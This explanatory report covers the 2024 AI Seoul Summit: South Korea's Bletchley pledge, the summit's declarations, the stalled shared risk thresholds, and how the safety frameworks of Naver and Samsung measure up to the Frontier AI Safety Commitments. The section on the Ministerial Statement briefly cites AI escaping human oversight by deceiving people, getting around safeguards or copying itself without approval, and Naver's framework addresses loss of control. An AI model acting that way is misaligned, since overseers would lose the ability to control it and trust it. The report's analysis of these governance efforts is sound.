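# South Korea's pledge to co-host the AI Seoul Summit, and what came of it

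## What South Korea promised at Bletchley Park in November 2023

The AI Seoul Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea made only limited promises at Bletchley. It joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of AI, and agreed to co-host a follow-up summit about six months later. In Seoul, the Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics signed safety commitments, and the South Korean government promised to set up a national AI safety institute.

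### Why Britain called a summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, about a week after dozens of experts had compared the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited their warning, and Sunak argued that no country could deal with the problem alone. He also had national reasons. The announcement ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and presented leaving the EU as a chance to act faster. Sunak wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

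The British wanted the summit to focus narrowly on frontier AI. The UK government's introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition sets no fixed level of ability, so the frontier moves as models improve. In late 2023 the term meant mainly large language models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) gives as examples.

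Within that field, the organisers focused on two dangers. One was misuse, such as someone using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system might not act in line with human values and intentions. They acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, entrench bias or automate jobs away, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle those problems better.

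The organisers had planned for around 100 participants. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150. Ministers from 28 countries, including China, attended alongside researchers, campaigners and company executives such as Elon Musk of Tesla and Sam Altman of OpenAI. UKTN counted 40 industry organisations on the guest list, half of them headquartered in the United States.

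### What the Bletchley Declaration binds anyone to do

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the participating governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI amplifying disinformation. They accepted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and named testing as one way to meet it.

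The countries' agenda was to identify the risks that worried all of them and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Each country would also develop domestic policies in proportion to the risk, while accepting that others might take different approaches.

The declaration does not oblige signatories to do anything in particular. Its operative verbs are "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". For example, governments encourage companies to be open, in ways that suit the context, about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The text sets no deadline for national policies, imposes no penalty for ignoring it, and creates no body to check on progress.

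According to the Chair's Summary, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law or regulation. The summary also records suggestions that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and that governments should test models early in training, well before release. Participants settled none of these questions and agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France.

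On the second day, participating governments and companies agreed on a plan for state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The countries also backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first version came out to coincide with the Seoul meeting.

### The Koreans at Bletchley

South Korea's delegate was Lee Jong-ho, head of the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). He said on the first day that governments must secure "adequate reliability and safety for AI", but "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology". The Korea Times also reported, in *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit*, that he called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations.

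Lee's condition did not put him at odds with the other ministers, since the Declaration itself includes a passage favouring "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. But Korea went further in its bilateral meetings. By MSIT's own account, the delegation described Korean policy as minimal regulation that would not hold back the industry (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance*, 2023).

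The Korean companies Samsung and Naver also attended. The Korea Times reported in *Samsung, Naver, gov't to attend AI safety summit in Britain* (2023) that the British government had invited Cheun Kyung-whoon, the president of Samsung Research, and Ha Jung-woo, a senior AI manager at Naver. Ha wrote on Facebook that the only Korean invitees were the government, Samsung Electronics and Naver, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Samsung to Attend UK AI Summit with Government Next Month*.

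Attending the summit did not commit Naver or Samsung to a safety policy. The seven developers that had published safety policies just before the summit were all North American or British: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participants urged other frontier developers to consider doing the same. Naver and Samsung did not make their own promises until the Seoul summit.

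### The exact wording of the hosting pledge

The Bletchley Declaration does not include South Korea's promise to host a summit. The signatories mentioned "future international AI Safety Summits" and closed by saying that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, but they did not name a host.

The pledge came the same day in a separate UK government press release. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) said that South Korea would "co-host a mini virtual summit on AI in the next 6 months" and that the next in-person summit would take place in France in a year's time. A Korean government spokesperson added that Lee was "delighted that Korea will be the co-hosts of the mini virtual summit". The Chair's Summary of 2 November repeated the pledge almost word for word.

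Other accounts from that week differ slightly. The British technology minister, Michelle Donelan, announced in her opening remarks that South Korea would host the next summit in six months' time. *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, did not mention Britain as co-host. *Yoon to attend global AI Safety Summit by videoconference* (2023), also in The Korea Times, paraphrased President Yoon Suk Yeol's office as saying that Korea would hold "a mini virtual summit in six months' time together with the British government". MSIT described a teleconference "six months from now".

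Read strictly, the British wording, "in the next 6 months", set a limit of 1 May 2024. The summit opened on 21 May, about three weeks late by that wording but roughly on time by the Korean wording, a difference of little importance.

MSIT called the planned meeting an interim review, where participants would check what had happened since Bletchley and discuss the agenda for the second summit, which then meant the one in France. Yoon's office gave the same purpose. But Lee was already using grander language. In its account of 8 November, MSIT described a small video conference, and a few paragraphs later Lee spoke of South Korea as co-host of the "next AI Safety Summit".

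The UK government was also inconsistent about the summit's format. When Yoon made a state visit to London later that month, it promised in *Landmark sci-tech deal with the Republic of Korea to boost cooperation* (2023) that the two countries would "co-host the next AI Safety Summit in 2024", without calling it "mini" or "virtual". But in the agreement that Sunak and Yoon signed during the visit, the UK government's *The Downing Street Accord* (2023), the two governments undertook to "endeavour to collaborate" on international AI governance, including by "co-hosting a mini, virtual Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit". They gave no date for the summit and described the accord as a political document.

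South Korea had therefore promised to co-host a small online meeting around May 2024, but had not promised any particular result. Nobody had said that companies would sign anything, and Lee had promised only to study the idea of a Korean safety institute. He told reporters in Seoul on 7 November that his ministry would conduct "in-depth reviews" of two ideas from Bletchley, a framework for AI safety testing and a research institute for AI safety, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*.

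### Why Seoul wanted the role

MSIT was open about wanting to influence AI norms, the principles and standards that governments come to share, with or without a treaty. It claimed at the top of its account of the trip that hosting would make South Korea "a global leader in normative discussions on AI". At the 7 November briefing, Lee said that Korea would do its utmost "to become the center of international discussions on AI norms". The role seems to have drawn attention quickly. According to MSIT, many countries asked the Korean delegation for meetings during the summit and encouraged it to look for additional agenda items.

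In September 2023, Yoon's government issued a Digital Bill of Rights, a charter with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Yoon presented it to the other summit leaders by video link on 2 November. He warned that fake news could threaten elections and that unequal access to digital technology was widening economic gaps, and he said everyone should share in the technology's benefits. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders* also reports his plan for an "AI Global Forum" to help set up an international AI body within the United Nations.

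Safety was one of five principles in the policy Yoon brought to Bletchley, whereas the British had built their summit around it. South Korea was therefore likely to want a broader discussion at the summit it co-hosted.

South Korea also had commercial and diplomatic interests at the summit. Lee argued for low-power AI chips to reduce AI's electricity use and carbon emissions, a natural theme for a country with a large chip industry. His delegation asked other governments to support Busan's bid for the 2030 World Expo.

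### From mini summit to AI Seoul Summit

In early 2024, MSIT convened an "AI Global Norm Advisory Group" of Korean experts to help prepare the May meeting and bring in the views of Korean industry and universities, according to Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Advisory Group Leading Global AI Norms... Preparing for Safety Summit*.

In April the two governments announced the details in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). The meeting, called the AI Seoul Summit, would take place on 21 and 22 May. Sunak and Yoon would chair an online session of leaders on the first day, and Donelan and Lee would host ministers in person in Seoul on the second. The in-person session went beyond the November pledge, which was for a virtual meeting.

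The new name dropped the word "safety", and the agenda expanded so that leaders and ministers would discuss innovation and inclusivity (a fair spread of AI's benefits) as well as safety. Lee said he hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion". The change suited Yoon's digital policy, but the UK government endorsed it too, and its *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed the same three priorities.

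Critics thought the wider agenda gave up what had made Bletchley distinctive among the many international meetings on AI. In *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found "some merit" in this complaint but judged the summit a success overall.

By the end of April, far fewer leaders and ministers were likely to attend than had gone to Bletchley, Reuters reported in an article that Daily Sabah ran as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). The Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend. The EU confirmed that its three chief technology regulators would not go, but did not rule out sending others. Brazil was undecided because the summit clashed with a G20 event. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had become one of the field's best-known critics, declined because an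 injury made flying difficult. Google DeepMind welcomed the summit but would not confirm its attendance.

The refusals don't necessarily mean that invitees had lost interest. The organisers had called the event a "mini summit" from the start, and some invitees were waiting for the larger gathering in France, which the French government had by then postponed to 2025. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, said it was absent because it was focusing on the French event. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, raised a more substantive doubt, telling Reuters that countries' approaches to AI differed so radically that it would be "difficult to move beyond what was agreed at Bletchley Park".

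On 20 May, the day before the summit opened, MSIT expected participants from more than 19 countries at the ministers' session, Asia Business Daily reported in *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Yoon's office had invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia to the online session. It had not invited China's leader, but China had confirmed that an official would join the ministers. The presidential office now wanted more than an interim review. A senior official told reporters to expect "noticeable progress from the Bletchley Declaration in defining what the risks are", and in how governments could assess them (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*).

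## The AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024

### The leaders' session on 21 May

Yoon and Sunak chaired the first day's session by video link, with Yoon speaking from the state guest house of the Blue House in Seoul. Turnout was better than the April reports had suggested. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*, the participants included US Vice President Kamala Harris and the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Singapore. António Guterres took part for the United Nations and Mathias Cormann for the OECD. Canada had said in April that it would not attend, but its prime minister, Justin Trudeau, joined online. So did Věra Jourová, one of three EU regulators who the bloc had said would not attend.

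Eleven business figures joined them, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Samsung Electronics' chairman Lee Jae-yong and Naver's founder Lee Hae-jin. OpenAI sent a vice president, Anna Makanju. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), a report for the state-run China Daily, noted doubts about the summit because fewer countries took part than at Bletchley and because OpenAI and Tesla had not sent their chief executives. But Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, was on the Korean list as the founder of xAI.

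The organisers planned to ask some participants how they were keeping their Bletchley promises, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Lee Hae-jin instead warned that a few dominant AI models could shape how future generations saw their own history and culture, according to Daum News' *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024). He offered Naver's help to countries that wanted "sovereign AI", meaning AI under their own control. His argument was about inclusivity, but it also served the commercial interests of Naver, which builds such models.

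### The ministers' session and the AI Global Forum

On 22 May, Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan chaired the ministers' session in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. In the first part, on safety, participants discussed the work of national AI safety institutes and the interim version of Bengio's scientific report. The second part was about AI's wider effects, including energy use, job losses, misinformation and bias.

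*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) lists 19 governments at the ministers' session, including China's. The UK government's list of participants in the whole summit has the same 19 plus Italy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese company Tencent also took part in the ministers' session.

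South Korea's foreign ministry ran a separate event, the AI Global Forum, in the same place on the same day. Most of the participants were also the same, according to CSIS. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo opened the forum, and 14 companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge there, as The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) reported.

Yoon had originally proposed the forum as a step towards an international AI body within the United Nations. In *Opening Remarks*, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul (2024) described the more modest purpose of coordinating the many existing initiatives on AI, and did not propose a new UN body. He said that fragmentation would lead to "a patchwork of regulations" that made compliance harder for companies and left people unsure of their rights.

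### What the governments agreed

The summit produced three government texts. None is a treaty, and none includes a penalty for governments that ignore it.

Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) at the leaders' session. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and said that international discussions on governing AI should cover all three. They also wanted different countries' AI governance frameworks to work together. They supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes and promised to include "a wide range of international stakeholders" in their discussions, but set no deadlines.

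Yoon argued that the declaration was an advance because heads of government had adopted it, whereas ministers had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. But it had far fewer backers than the earlier declaration.

The same eleven parties annexed a second text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It deals with research. The signatories wanted their scientists to use compatible methods, so that one country's findings would be useful in another. They listed steps that this "may include":

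- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging or jointly building tests and data sets
- setting up shared technical resources.

They also stated an ambition to form an international network, which became the main vehicle for cooperation between the institutes.

The third text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), had the most support, from 27 countries and the EU, and the most detail on safety. The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, and in promoting credible external testing of models that could pose severe risks. They said such risks could come from a model's ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or from its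 ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human approval.

Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers said they wanted small firms and universities to have easier access to AI resources, and developing countries to have a larger role in AI governance. They also encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips, which Lee had promoted at Bletchley.

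Governments could support the statement without attending. Eight of the 27 governments that supported it, including Chile, Kenya, the Netherlands and New Zealand, are not on the British list of participants.

### China's place in the two sessions

China was in the opposite position. It is the only government on the participants list that did not back the Ministerial Statement.

The hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session, so it had no part in the Seoul Declaration or the Statement of Intent. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 history of British AI policy, says China "refrained from signing" the declaration, which is misleading because China's leaders were not at the meeting that adopted it. A Chinese official did attend the ministers' session, but China did not join the text adopted there. Neither host published a reason.

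China's participation in Seoul roughly followed the arrangement at Bletchley. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, but Britain left it off the list of "like-minded" participants for the second. China's science ministry later said that Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting that day anyway (The Japan Times, 2023). In Seoul the hosts were more open about China's presence. The UK government noted in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that China had taken part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety".

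Chinese organisations went further than their government. The developer Zhipu AI joined the company commitments on the first day. At the ministers' session, Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, called for international "red lines", meaning risks that no country should tolerate. He wanted a network of testers in every major centre of AI development to watch for models approaching those lines, and a set of agreed responses if a model crossed one. Tse did not represent the Chinese government, but his proposal was close to what the 27 governments were about to endorse.

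### How the summit compared with the pledge

South Korea kept its November pledge to co-host the summit and exceeded it on most points. It fell short only on the date, as the summit opened on 21 May, 20 days after the British limit of 1 May.

The leaders met online as planned, and the ministers also met in person for a day, which was more than the original plan included. South Korea and the United Kingdom shared the hosting, with a Korean and a Briton chairing each session together, but South Korea held the AI Global Forum alone.

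The programme allowed time for the interim review that MSIT had planned. The three texts were additions to that plan. They were weaker as a review, since none of them assesses whether governments or companies had done what they had said at Bletchley they would do.

Some observers had expected much less. In *The global AI safety movement is already dead*, published in Fast Company Middle East as the summit began, the Newcastle University researcher Igor Szpotakowski described a low-key event with "no major announcements from political leaders or companies". He suggested that the two hosts lacked the influence to draw other leaders. The event was smaller than Bletchley, as he said, but it did produce major announcements.

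### The dispute over the wider agenda

With innovation and inclusivity on the agenda, half of the ministers' programme was about matters other than safety.

The Korean government made the main case for the broader agenda. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in Yoon's office, told reporters before the summit that participants would discuss risks and benefits "in a balanced manner", Nam reported. Afterwards the office argued that the broader agenda had made the series the only summit-level forum for AI governance as a whole. Cho gave a more practical account, saying that South Korea had offered a common direction so that the various international AI initiatives could fit together, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*.

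Some campaigners also welcomed the change, for different reasons. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the summit's main achievement was to cover more known harms, in areas such as work, people's rights and the market power of large companies, and to focus less on speculative ones. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thought that governments should discuss every kind of risk. But she also praised the summits as the only international forum where safety dominated the agenda, which is hard to sustain as the agenda broadens.

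The guest list was not very inclusive. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that took part in the summit, told Computer Weekly that the lack of trade unions and civil society groups at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied".

The case against the wider agenda is that many other bodies already discuss innovation and development, while few governments meet to talk about the most dangerous models. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS gave this argument some credit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher, made it more fully in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He warned that combining extreme risks with economic growth and social harms in one summit would create tension between the groups that cared about each, and would produce "watered down outputs". He wanted a separate process for safety.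 *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) offers a compromise in which a summit could cover other subjects as long as advanced AI kept its own core track.

Seoul came fairly close to that compromise. Safety had its own ministerial session, and the Ministerial Statement was more specific about dangerous capabilities than the Bletchley Declaration. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself wrote that Seoul had advanced Bletchley's aims, and directed his criticism at Paris. The charge that the wider agenda diluted the summit therefore looks weak, judging by what the governments signed.

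But there is little sign that it broadened support either. Twenty-seven countries backed the most widely supported Seoul text, one fewer than had backed the Bletchley Declaration, and China was no longer among them.

The AI Action Summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was a stronger test because its agenda was even wider. Fifty-eight countries, including China and South Korea, signed its final statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. But the United States and the United Kingdom, home to most of the leading developers, refused to sign. Laura Caroli reported in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that the Americans disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. The broader approach therefore brought in more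 governments but lost two that mattered a great deal for frontier AI.

Blaming Seoul for this would be unfair. French officials had told CSIS by May 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics at the Paris summit, and the American government had changed since then.

### What became of the shared risk thresholds

The most concrete plan in the Ministerial Statement concerned risk thresholds. For governments, a threshold would mark the point at which a model's risks would be severe without steps to reduce them. Donelan distinguished this from the companies' task of setting levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model.

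The British press release said the governments had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". In the more cautious statement they adopted, they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, roughly nine months later. The statement does not name a government or organisation to lead the work.

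The OECD and other organisations held a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI systems, which closed in September 2024. Among other things, the OECD asked whether the computing power behind a model was a suitable basis for a threshold, and what rules should apply to a system that crossed one. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the results of a consultation and a survey of 166 experts, carried out between August and October 2024. The paper concludes that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

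The OECD and Britain's AI safety institute held an expert panel discussion, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, in Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the main summit. Their notice for the event cited the ambition that ministers had agreed in Seoul. The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) does not mention thresholds. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but made no proposals of the kind the ministers had planned.

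Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused the organisers of ignoring Seoul's promises entirely. This is correct about the Paris statement but overlooks the panel. South Korea shares the responsibility because it co-chaired the Seoul summit and signed the Paris statement, though it did not control the French agenda.

Researchers have continued to work on thresholds without an agreement between governments. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published a month after the Paris summit, took up the Seoul ministers' stated intention and offered recommendations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) reported that there was still no single, universally accepted set of thresholds.

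Companies have their own thresholds, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found in July that these differed substantially, even in which risks they covered. The paper proposes a common minimum for cyberattacks, biological risks and the automation of AI research, and a shared way of measuring them.

Measurement is probably the harder part. Developers use the phrase "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) points out that phrases like this identify the right worry but are not precise enough to enforce consistently. The ministers' own phrase, "meaningfully assist", has the same weakness, because they did not specify how much help would count.

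## What Naver and Samsung signed, and what they published

The governments never agreed on shared risk thresholds, but on the summit's first day 16 companies promised to set their own. Naver and Samsung Electronics were the only Korean firms among them. Naver published a framework on severe risks within four weeks, then issued a new version in July 2026 that leaves out the strictest parts of the first. Samsung also published a framework, but it is not about severe risks.

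### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies' promises are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. The UK government published them on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and had added more signatories to the page by February 2025. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts four later signatories, for a total of 20.

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025. The full text, copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first four, companies promise to:

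- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them and give examples
- explain which mitigations will keep risks within those thresholds
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy it at all if mitigations cannot bring the risk back down.

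The other four cover improving these methods, assigning responsibility for them, telling the public about them and explaining how outsiders are involved. Companies may change their approach, but they have to publish the change and their reasons.

The promise to stop depends on the thresholds. If a company has never said how much risk is too much, nobody outside it can tell whether it should have stopped.

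### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May Naver and Samsung also joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, with Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and eight foreign companies. Cisco joined in August. The text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), follows the summit's three themes. Signatories promised internal risk management policies, safety research, help for start-ups, training for workers and AI services for vulnerable people.

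The pledge is much easier to keep than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It mentions them approvingly, but it doesn't require a company to set thresholds, publish a framework or hold back a model.

It is unclear who recruited Naver and Samsung to the stricter text. The British and Korean governments announced it jointly, without saying which had approached each company. Either government could have done so, since Britain had invited both firms to Bletchley and MSIT ran the Korean side of the Seoul summit. The Korean government's role in the Business Pledge is clearer. Lee Jong-ho announced it alongside company representatives, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*.

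The companies' leaders also offer little explanation of why they signed. Lee Hae-jin spoke about sovereign AI at the leaders' session, and Samsung does not quote its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, in its own account of the summit.

### Naver's framework of June 2024

Naver published its AI Safety Framework (ASF) on 17 June 2024, almost eight months before the deadline. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* described it as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. In its press release, Naver linked the framework to its plans to sell sovereign AI abroad. Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said that local understanding affects an AI system's safety as well as its performance.

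The framework covers two risks. One is loss of control, which Naver (2024) defined as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". The other is misuse, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

To address the risk of loss of control, Naver planned to review frontier models every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. It said the computing power used in training could indicate performance, because larger models usually perform better.

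Suppose, with invented figures, that on 1 January Naver reviews a model that took 10²⁴ calculations to train. The next review is due on 1 April. If Naver finishes a successor in February that took 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, it reviews the new model straight away. If the successor took 4 × 10²⁴, the review can wait until April.

Computing power is a rough indicator, since better training methods can improve a model a great deal without using more of it. More seriously, Naver set a timetable for reviews but did not say what the reviewers would test for or what result would be intolerable.

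For misuse, Naver sorted AI systems by their purpose and by how much they needed safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| **Special purpose** | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

A model built to help chemists develop new materials, which is close to an example in Naver's press release, has a special purpose. If it needs few safeguards, Naver opens it only to qualified users. If tests then show that it can also design chemical weapons, Naver moves it to the "do not deploy" cell. Naver holds back a general chatbot with the same knowledge only until the safeguards work.

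The "do not deploy" cell was the nearest Naver came to the promised stopping rule. But it applied only to deployment, whereas the Commitments also cover development, and Naver described such cases as arising "in theory". In the press release, which was softer still, Naver said it would withhold systems with extensive safety needs, whatever their purpose, until it had reduced the risks. It did not define the line between a low and a high need for safeguards.

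### Two copies of the 2024 text

Naver posted the framework in English on the website of Clova, its AI brand, on 7 August 2024. The copy now on its corporate website is also headed Naver (2024) and has the original June date on the cover, but it names the "NAVER AI Safety Center" as its manager. Naver did not set up that centre until March 2026, so it must have edited the file more than 20 months after the cover date, and it did not list the changes.

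Both copies contain the same rules, including the three-month reviews and the "do not deploy" cell. The corporate copy has an extra section, "Looking Ahead", about developing sovereign AI with other countries and working with AI safety institutes. This section may be a translation of part of the original that Naver left out of the Clova post, since the June 2024 press release already described the sovereign AI plans and the English file still contains a stray Korean heading. The edits look harmless, but readers have to compare the copies to see that.

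### Version 2.0, July 2026

Naver (2026) published ASF 2.0 on 7 July 2026. The first framework was about models, while the new one is about the services Naver builds with them, such as search and shopping.

Naver now has nine risk categories. Each combines one of three groups the company wants to protect (users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with one of three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). For example, a shopping agent that misled its user into overpaying would threaten the user's economic value.

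Naver then uses an impact matrix to decide how much care a service needs. If a service could seriously affect people and is in a field where South Korea's AI Basic Act recognises "high-impact" AI, Naver assesses its impact before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. A service in such a field with less impact, or a general service with a high expected impact, needs tailored safety measures before launch. For a narrow, low-impact service, Naver sets basic measures and deals with problems after launch.

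Oversight has three layers. Service teams apply the framework. The AI Safety Center and a risk management working group support and check those teams, and the board makes the final decisions. This structure is clearer than the 2024 one and makes one dedicated unit responsible for safety across the company.

But version 2.0 drops the loss-of-control category, the three-month reviews, the sixfold trigger and the "do not deploy" cell from the 2024 framework. It also no longer mentions biochemical weapons, although an attack with them would presumably fall under the physical safety of members of society. The strictest cell in the new matrix calls for an assessment, but Naver does not say what result would prevent a launch. The board could still refuse one, but no published rule would require it to.

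Naver gives three reasons for the new approach: it is putting AI into more of its services, those services now combine several models, and the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said that making a single model safe was no longer enough when tens of millions of people use services built from several models (Lee So-Hyun, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*, 2026).

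These are good reasons for adding services to the framework, but they don't explain why Naver removed loss of control. Naver expects AI services to "autonomously reason and act" on behalf of users, which if anything makes control more important. The Commitments call for public reasons when a company changes its approach, and Naver has given none for this removal.

It is also unclear whether the 2024 text still applies, though version 2.0 has probably replaced it. Naver now calls the 2024 text "ASF Beta", and Lee describes version 2.0 as an update of it. But Naver has not said that it withdrew the older text, and still hosts it. The new centre's name on the cover is weak evidence, because Naver could have added it between March and July 2026, before version 2.0 came out.

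In September, Naver published a progress report on how it applies ASF 2.0 to its services, according to Jeong's *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (2026). The headline of Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) cites 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks. That suggests Naver is using the framework, but running many checks does not replace setting a threshold.

### Samsung's framework

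Samsung released its five-page *AI Safety Framework* around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance rather than in a data centre.

Half of Samsung's process is data and model governance. Staff check the quality and privacy of data before using it, and keep standard records of each data set and model. The other half is testing. Samsung uses public benchmarks to measure problems such as toxicity, bias and untruthfulness, and has a red team that attacks models to find their weaknesses.

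The testing has four phases:

1. In planning, staff identify possible threats and set the scope.
2. In analysis and design, they assess the risks and choose or design the tests.
3. In evaluation and testing, they compare the model with others and attack it in an isolated environment.
4. In operation and maintenance, developers fix the weaknesses and the evaluators plan a second assessment.

If the red team found that a phone assistant leaked personal data, for instance, the developers might retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators would test again. Samsung does not say what happens if the model also fails the second test. It sets no threshold for severe risks and no condition for halting development or deployment.

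Samsung Electronics is on the governments' original list of 16 signatories to the Commitments, but Samsung does not mention them in its own account of the summit. Its page *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, last updated on 26 June 2026, says that the company joined the Business Pledge and fulfilled it partly by announcing the framework. Publishing a framework was not part of the Business Pledge, but signatories to the Commitments agreed to publish one by the summit where Samsung announced its own. The timing suggests that Samsung was answering the Commitments, though it chose to measure itself against the Business Pledge, which is easier to meet.

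### Clause by clause

The table below compares the published frameworks with the Commitments. It cannot show what either company does in private.

| Commitment | Naver, 2024 | Naver, version 2.0 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a severe-risk framework by February 2025 | Yes, in June 2024 | Came later, and focuses on services | Published a framework, but not on severe risks |
| I. Assess risks | Partly: regular reviews, but no test methods | Partly: assessments before launch for the riskiest services | Partly: tests for everyday harms and security |
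| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No: only "low" and "high" | No | No |
| III. Explain mitigations | Partly: restricted access and safeguards | Partly: measures to suit each service | Partly: retraining or a safer model |
| IV. Stop if risks stay too high | Partly: deployment only | No stated condition | No |
| V. Keep improving | Partly: a general promise to update | Partly: feeds new risks back into the categories | Partly: updates processes when laws change |
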